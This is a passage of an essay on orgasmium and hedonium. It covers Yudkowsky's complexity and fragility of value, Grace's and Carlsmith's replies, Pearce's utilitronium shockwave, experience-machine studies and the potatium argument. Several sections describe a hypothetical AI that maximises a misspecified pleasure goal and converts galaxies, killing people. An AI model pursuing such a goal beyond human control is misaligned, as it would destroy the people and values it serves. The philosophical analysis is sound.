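Yudkowsky points to the Busy Beaver problem as a hint that deep insights never run out. The problem asks how long a simple computer with *N* internal states can run before it stops. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The answer for five is 47,176,870, which was still a conjecture when he wrote. Mathematicians proved it in 2024. No single method can produce every answer, so there is always something left to learn. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and concedes that an eternity of slightly larger Busy Beavers might not be much of an adventure.

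Some readers sided with Peer. One said that orgasmium didn't horrify them, and that they would sooner dread an eternity of proving theorems, "like Sysiphus". Another asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve even four legs, "so that you could then make a table?" A third pointed out that Peer hasn't exhausted anything. In the novel, a piece of his own software assigns him new passions at random, and table legs happened to follow opera and group theory. That seems the better reading, and it means that Peer's trouble, if he has any, is that he cares about things only because a program selected them.

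Yudkowsky can't object to all such editing, because he allows some himself. *In Praise of Boredom*, another post in the sequence, says that a self-editing mind could reasonably exempt some things from boredom, just as breathing already doesn't bore us. He would exempt very low-level processes and very general ones, such as valuing conscious beings, but carving furniture falls somewhere in between. This line is sensible, but a committed hedonist would draw it elsewhere and exempt bliss.

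The sequence's main contribution is probably its list of what orgasmium lacks. The LessWrong Wiki's *Fun theory* entry lists beauty, love, company, learning and challenge alongside pleasure, and describes wireheading as the mistake of maximising only one of them.

### Wanting without liking

Luke Muehlhauser, who later helped write the chapter with the all-powerful genie, tried in 2011 to support Yudkowsky's view with neuroscience. He began with a harsher version of Nozick's machine. Scientists connect your brain to a device that gives you maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life, then fire you into deep space at nearly the speed of light so nobody can interfere. Most people he asked said no. But people can misjudge their own desires, so he turned to experiments that measure wanting and liking separately.

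Rats and human babies both show liking on their faces, licking their lips at sugar and gaping at bitter tastes, and hungry rats lick more. Wanting depends heavily on the brain chemical dopamine. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but don't show more signs of enjoying it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as other people do. Rats deprived of salt for the first time want very salty water before they have ever found it pleasant. Muehlhauser concluded that we want more than pleasure, and so an AI that maximises pleasure wouldn't give us what we want.

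The distinction between wanting and liking has lasted. Berridge, who did much of the research on it, was still relying on it in 2018. Scientific American reports that the brain systems that generate pleasure are more restricted and more complex than researchers had thought.

The experiments support Muehlhauser's first conclusion better than his second. They are strong evidence against the theory that people and animals only ever pursue pleasure. But a smoker who hates smoking and can't stop also wants something without liking it. Few people would ask an AI to satisfy that kind of want, and a hedonist could fairly cite the same experiments as a reason to ignore wants and maximise liking. Supporting Yudkowsky requires evidence about wants that people endorse on reflection, as he endorses his wish to make real discoveries, and experiments on salt-starved rats provide little of it.

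### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky's view became known through two theses that people often treat as one. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* entry defines the first, complexity of value, as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces something, so the thesis is that nobody could compress what we care about into a few simple rules. The second, fragility of value, is that an AI with nearly all of our values, but with one small piece missing, could still create a future that most of us would reject, just as dialling one wrong digit of a friend's ten-digit phone number doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

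Another article, also called *Complexity of value*, adds the qualification that AI preferences have no solution that is both simple and "non-meta". An instruction such as "do what people would want if they knew more" is short, but it works only by referring to human brains, which still contain all the complexity.

*Value is Fragile* (2009) gives three examples of a future missing just one value. A mind without boredom might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that valued the right feelings, but not what the feelings are about, would feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend without having done either. A mind that valued everything except experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky wasn't sure this was possible. He claims that more than one omission would be fatal by itself, but not that every omission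 would be.

Orgasmium vividly illustrates both theses but proves neither. According to LessWrong, people who dislike the idea use its undesirability to argue that not all terminal values reduce to happiness. If they are right, at least two things are worth having, but two values could still fit in a fairly short rule, such as "pleasure, but varied". The endless replay is a much better test of fragility, because orgasmium drops love, learning, freedom and novelty all at once and so can't show what happens when only one value is missing.

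Complex values don't have to lead to a complex future. A chess program may use millions of numbers to judge a position and then just take the queen. Someone with very complicated values could likewise weigh them all and conclude that uniform bliss is best. Simple rules can also produce complex results. A very short program can print the digits of pi for ever without settling into a repeating pattern, though nobody thinks that would make a good future. Yudkowsky's case against orgasmium therefore depends on *which* things people value, not on how many bits it takes to write them down.

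### Is value really fragile?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that Yudkowsky's examples all set some component of value to zero. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But image generators that have learned from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory does leave it out, and a programmer writing down human values from memory might make a similar omission. Grace suspects this was closer to the plan in 2009. She asks what *small* error would be catastrophic. It is hard to believe that an AI would ruin the universe by valuing satisfaction slightly more, relative to joy, than it should.

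This greatly weakens the fragility argument as a general warning about AI that learns from people. It weakens the original story less, because an AI whose only goal is happiness lacks other human values from the start.

The best reply to Grace is that a generator produces *typical* faces, whereas a maximiser looks for the highest score. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains this reasoning in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), calling it "extremal Goodhart". As with Hibbard's happiness recogniser, a slightly wrong goal can look fine in familiar cases but fail once an AI searches far beyond them.

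A toy example shows when this happens. Suppose a future needs both pleasure and novelty, and an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between them. The future's true worth is the square root of pleasure times novelty, so a future without either one is worthless. The best split is 50–50, which is worth 50. An AI that multiplies the two as it should, but gives pleasure somewhat too much weight, might choose 60–40. That split is worth about 49, so Grace would be right not to worry.

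Now suppose the AI has learned to *add* pleasure and novelty, and counts pleasure as very slightly more important. It spends all 100 units on pleasure, and the future is worth nothing. Yet its error would have been hard to spot in ordinary life, where people have some of each. At a split of 55–45, the true formula gives 49.7 and a simple average gives 50. Whether a small error is harmless depends on its shape as well as its size, and on how far the AI pushes. (A hedonist would reject the example at the first step, since it assumes that pleasure without novelty is worthless.)

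Carlsmith doesn't treat the argument as airtight, and he finds it awkward that it applies to humans as well as machines. Several of his friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky says would contain almost no value, in which perfect experiences are repeated for ever or enjoyed inside experience machines. If they would still endorse these futures after careful reflection, they would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as a badly built AI, at least if they had as much power. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that reflection would lead everybody to the same values. He does expect that a great many humans would create a far better future than a machine that only wants paperclips. If so, value can survive some differences in what people want, and it is less fragile than the slogan suggests.

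Hedonists face this problem too, even though their goal is simple. Yudkowsky has claimed that as you alter an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what the AI creates "falls off rapidly". Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions over the precise definition of optimal pleasure, one wanting hedonium-1 and another hedonium-2. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky says, each faction would regard the other's universe as almost worthless.

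## The case for a universe of pleasure, and the replies to it

Carlsmith's feuding utilitarians are hypothetical, but a few real people think that filling space with pleasure would be the best thing intelligent life could do. To them, an AI that made orgasmium would have the right goal. The writer most closely associated with the idea doesn't quite hold this view.

### Pearce's shockwave

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the British philosopher David Pearce argues that classical (hedonistic) utilitarianism seems to require converting all accessible matter and energy into utilitronium. Classical utilitarians care about pleasure as much in the distant future as today, so the requirement applies even though the technology may be centuries away. Self-copying probes would spread the conversion at close to the speed of light, in what Pearce calls a "utilitronium shockwave". In the excerpt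 on Qualia Computing, the wave crosses our galaxy, then the local cluster and supercluster, and probably stops there because the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach.

Converting the universe into pleasure would also end intelligent life. Pearce suggests that this may make classical utilitarianism more dangerous than negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering. People usually think the negative version is the dangerous one, because it seems to recommend painlessly destroying the world. But a negative utilitarian has nothing left to do once suffering is gone, while a classical utilitarian still has to turn the rest of the universe into pleasure. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so he is describing the consequences of a theory he doesn't hold.

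Pearce instead wants "gradients of intelligent bliss". An intelligent mind has to respond differently to good and bad news, which it can't do if everything feels equally wonderful. But it needs only differences between its feelings, and those feelings could all be pleasant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's mood now runs from −5 to 5. Genetic engineering might make it run from 90 to 100, and the person could still avoid hot stoves and prefer Mozart to Morrissey. Pearce thinks nearly any ethical theory could accept this, as long as it isn't committed to preserving involuntary suffering.

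A strict classical utilitarian would accept moods below the maximum only while somebody still has to be clever enough to build the probes. After that, a mood of 95 is worse than one of 100, and thinking uses energy that could produce more pleasure. Pearce also warns against confusing the shockwave with wireheading. Wireheads have no urge to convert anyone else, so only a civilisation that had resisted wireheading could launch a shockwave. Wireheads who don't raise children will also be outbred by people who do.

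### Hedonium and dolorium

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), the essay that gave hedonium its name, Carl Shulman imagined computers that could run animal nervous systems on much less energy than animals use. Hedonium would be hardware optimised for pleasure per unit of energy, and its opposite, dolorium, would be optimised for pain. Shulman asked whether a joule could produce as much pleasure as pain, and by default he expected, on grounds of symmetry, that it could.

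That may seem wrong, since the worst pains seem more intense than the best pleasures. The usual evolutionary explanation is that an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds, to a predator or a fire, but can't gain nearly as much in the same time. Natural selection therefore favoured more extreme pain, but an engineer designing minds from scratch wouldn't have that reason to make pain more intense than pleasure.

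Shulman proposed using trade-offs between hedonium and dolorium to distinguish between kinds of utilitarian. A classical utilitarian would score a future with 900 galaxies of hedonium and 100 of equally intense dolorium at 900 − 100 = 800, and would prefer it to an empty universe. Someone who thinks pain matters ten times as much as equally intense pleasure would score it at 900 − 1,000 = −100, and would prefer the empty universe.

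Knutsson objects that this test mixes two disagreements. Two utilitarians might reject the trade for different reasons, one because they think pain matters more and the other because they think a joule can produce more of it. He also notes that using the same energy wouldn't make pleasure and pain hardware equally easy to build, and pain hardware might be easier to design. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether pleasure and pain are symmetrical at all. On some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent, so hedonium could be no better than perfect contentment.

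Bostrom brought the word to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence*. In the passage quoted on the page *Hedonium*, the AI he describes may first make "computronium" (matter arranged as well as possible for computing) and then run euphoric digital minds on it.

### Why someone might want it

The strongest argument for hedonium starts from how we know that pleasure is good. If you put your hand in a fire, you don't need a theory to tell you that something bad is happening. Pearce says that the "ought" is built into the experience itself. The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, argues that we get our very concepts of good and bad from what pleasure and pain feel like. The argument for hedonium then goes roughly as follows:

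1. We know from the inside that pleasure is good.
2. We have no comparable access to the value of anything else. Our belief that achievement or variety matters could be a useful habit left by evolution and upbringing.
3. If the goodness is in the feeling, it doesn't depend on whose feeling it is, so a tile's pleasure counts as much as yours.
4. More of what is good is better, so the best universe contains as much pleasure as possible.

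The second step is the weakest. Pleasure could be the easiest good to detect without being the only one. Introspective evidence is also less clear than the argument requires. Some meditators who can produce intense pleasure whenever they choose say they get tired of it and want to do something else. A hedonist can reply that these meditators are mistaken, or that the tiredness reduces the pleasure, but then the claim that pleasure is the only good no longer comes directly from experience.

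The third step also needs the further claim that anyone who fully grasped a pain would be moved to stop it. Pearce concedes that even if everyone seeks their own happiness, it doesn't follow that everyone seeks universal happiness, and gives Genghis Khan as an example. He answers that a true superintelligence would understand every possible first-person perspective and act accordingly. But a skilled torturer may understand a victim's perspective very well, so understanding alone doesn't guarantee kindness.

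A defender of hedonium could argue, without relying on objective moral truths, that you would want it if you imagined it properly. Most people picture an endless repeated moment and feel bored, but the boredom is theirs, since hedonium by definition isn't bored. Because sameness is tedious in ordinary life and variety is exciting, we learn to value variety even when a thought experiment has removed the tedium. The same goes for the suspicion that bliss must have a hangover, which people may have learned from drugs.

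This argument works well against people who object only that hedonium sounds dull. It works less well against someone who wants their friends to exist, because that person may value friendship for its own sake and not as a sign of pleasure. To persuade them, the defender has to assume that only how moments feel matters, which is the point they disagree on.

### How many people hold this view?

Few people seem to support the idea. Pearce, who has more sympathy with it than most, says that it leaves "almost everyone cold" and can motivate only a rare kind of "hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity. The post *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* tried to interest effective altruists, whose movement aims to work out how to do the most good and contains many utilitarians. It argues that even a slight increase in the odds of a shockwave would do more good than almost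 anything else, and says that this isn't meant as a parody of utilitarianism.

The replies were mostly unenthusiastic. One reader wanted a lot of that matter used for art, culture and diverse conscious beings. Another thought converting nearly everything would be a bad idea unless you were extraordinarily confident in your ethics, and preferred to let humanity survive and think about it first. A third said that even a believer should work on human survival and better spaceflight, because it is centuries too early for hedonium research. This makes supporters hard to count, because a sincere one might act like anyone else who worries about human extinction.

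### What the experience-machine studies found

Hedonists have long suspected that people refuse Nozick's machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They might fear that it would break down, or dislike giving up the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the question. He asked American undergraduates to imagine a stranger telling them that they had, by mistake, spent their whole lives inside an experience machine. They could go back to reality, or stay and forget the conversation.

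When the story gave no details of their real life, 46 per cent of students chose to stay. The share was 87 per cent when the story made them really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50 per cent when it made them really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only about two dozen students, so the difference between 46 and 50 per cent is too small to be meaningful.

If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, far more people should have chosen to leave, especially those told that their real life was in Monaco. De Brigard attributes the choice to stay to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what we already have. But the people who stayed needn't be hedonists either. Someone who has just learned that their marriage is simulated may stay because they still love their spouse.

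Dan Weijers tried to remove both problems in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). 84 per cent of his participants refused a version of the original offer. Another version concerned a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on other people and assume that the machine worked perfectly. When asked what would be best for the stranger himself, 55 per cent chose the machine.

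This large change shows that the usual refusal is poor evidence for what people value. However, 45 per cent still chose reality for someone whose real life had been much less pleasant, which was the wrong choice if hedonism is true.

People's answers also depend on the method of delivery. In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would accept the machine, 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. People seem to object less when the offer interferes less with their lives. Professional philosophers are less willing to enter the machine than any of these groups. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, 13 per cent of them said they would enter and 77 per cent said they wouldn't.

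These studies weaken the best-known argument against hedonism, but they offer little support for hedonium. Participants chose between two rich lives, each with friends and projects or at least the appearance of them, rather than whether to become a pleasure circuit. Status quo bias also can't fully explain why people dislike hedonium, because they can dislike the idea of converting an empty galaxy, where nobody has a life to lose.

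### Would the tiles feel anything?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a problem for small happy minds in *Hedonium's Semantic Problem* (2015). He drew on an idea behind John Searle's Chinese room argument, that a system can shuffle symbols by rules without the symbols meaning anything, so calling a variable "happiness" doesn't make the computer happy. In a person, a brain state is connected to a body, memories, wants and the outside world. If the AI removes those connections to save energy, it may also remove whatever made the state pleasure rather than some other signal.

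One reply is that pleasure doesn't have to be about anything. Pearce observes that orgasmic bliss has no "intentional object", the philosophers' term for what a mental state is about. This answers part of the objection, since a tile might not need a world to be pleased with. But it doesn't show that a tile could feel pleasure without the rest of a mind, because all orgasms so far have occurred in animals with minds.

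Experiments might help, but *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* reports that nobody has built hedonium, tried to build it or drawn up a blueprint. (Illusionists are philosophers who think that consciousness, as people usually conceive of it, is an illusion.) According to the post, building it doesn't seem impossible, since most philosophers of mind think mental states are physical states. It is hard to see what a successful test would look like, though. A tile that displayed "I am happy" wouldn't prove that it was happy, and a tile without language couldn't display even that. Anyone who launched the probes would be risking the reachable universe on a theory of consciousness that might be wrong.

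### More pleasure or more happy lives?

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* argues that even if the tiles do feel pleasure, they could still leave out what made utilitarianism attractive. At present, the way to create more pleasure is to improve the lives of people and animals, because nothing else feels any. Future technology could create pleasure without improving anyone's life. An AI might simulate a man about to propose, let him hear "yes", and repeat those few seconds for ever. That would take much less computation than simulating the years in which the couple got to know each other.

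A hedonist might reply that consciousness might require something like a life, with plans and a sense of time. The post answers that this would be a lucky coincidence. It compares the hedonist to someone who thinks national income ultimately matters and defends this view by saying that income always goes along with welfare. If that person would stop caring about income once it no longer went along with welfare, they never cared about income for its own sake.

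The comparison is a problem for people who became utilitarians because they wanted happy lives. A committed hedonist can accept the loop and say that the years of courtship mattered only for the pleasure in them. But this makes the view less appealing, because slogans about the greatest happiness of the greatest number bring to mind a crowd of people, while the loop contains only a few seconds of one man's life.

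### The potatium argument

Hedonium might feel faint pleasure, as Knutsson suggested, or supreme bliss, depending on how many more resources intense experiences require. Pearce asks whether a few planet-sized "Jupiter minds" with sublime experiences would be better than a vast number of tiny pleasures, and leaves the question open. The economist Philip Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, argues that if more intense experiences require disproportionately more resources, robots trying to maximise total welfare would create a lot of mediocre ones. The name presumably refers to Derek Parfit's phrase "muzak and potatoes", for lives barely worth living.

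Here is an illustration with invented costs. Suppose a being with pleasure level *w* costs 4 + *w*² units of energy to run. The 4 pays for having a mind at all, and *w*² pays for the pleasure. An AI with 800 units to spend has these options, among others:

| Pleasure level | Cost of each being | Number of beings | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
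| 10 | 104 | 7 | 70 |

Pleasure per unit of resources is 0.2 at level 1, 0.25 at level 2 and 0.2 at level 4. Level 2 is the best choice, so the AI makes a hundred moderately happy beings and no ecstatic ones.

With this relationship between pleasure and resources, the best level of pleasure is the square root of the fixed amount of resources each mind needs. If the AI could run a bare mind on 1 unit instead of 4, the best level would fall from 2 to 1. It could then run 400 beings at level 1, for a total of 400. Oddly, this means that the more resources the AI saves by removing memory, language and so on, as in the stripped-down minds that Bostrom describes, the less pleasure each mind should feel.

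The result changes if the AI runs out of room for minds before it runs out of energy. With room for only 50 beings, it could use 16 units on each, which gives a level of about 3.5 and a total of about 173. Stopping at level 2 would give a total of 100 and leave half the energy unused. Trammell similarly argues that, over a finite period, spreading to new planets brings diminishing returns, so the robots have more reason to improve the planets they already hold.

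Nobody knows how many resources minds of different sizes would need to produce pleasure. If large minds did so more efficiently than small ones, maximising pleasure would mean building Jupiter-sized minds after all. But a classical utilitarian inspired by the thought of endless ecstasy should ask whether a universe of mild contentment would inspire them too.

### Replacing people, or leaving them alone

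Most people would first object that the AI would have to kill them, which a classical utilitarian counts as a small loss compared with the pleasure of the tiles. One could add that our wish to go on living is a poor guide to what is good for us, since evolution gave the same wish to miserable animals. But our liking for pleasure also evolved, so a hedonist who trusts it while dismissing the wish to live relies heavily on the claim that we know pleasure's value directly from experiencing it.

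Most defenders would rather avoid the conflict by leaving inhabited regions alone. Pearce suggests starting the utilitronium shockwave outside the region where people live, leaving them an island of intelligent bliss in a universe of utilitronium. He thinks most objectors would care no more about this than about someone converting a rock on the far side of the moon. The cause-area post also proposes sparing every solar system that contains life, partly as a hedge in case something besides pleasure matters. Bostrom's version, quoted in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, keeps the whole Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants, and turns about a hundred billion other galaxies into hedonium.

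This looks like a very good bargain for the hedonist, who gives up about one part in a hundred billion of the universe, which is still far more than humanity has ever used. People with their own ambitions for the other galaxies would lose, such as the reader who wanted art and culture there. They would need a bargain that divided the universe more evenly. Even someone who thinks hedonium is worthless, rather than bad, would lose whatever else those galaxies might have held.

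The bargain depends on people being able to choose the AI's values. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* considers what would happen if there were an objectively true morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel compelled to follow. If that morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, a superintelligence built for a different purpose would end up making hedonium, and we would all die. The paper is sceptical that morality works like this. If it doesn't, the designers could write a preserve into the AI's goal, but they would have to do so from the start, because an AI told only to maximise pleasure would convert the Milky Way too.
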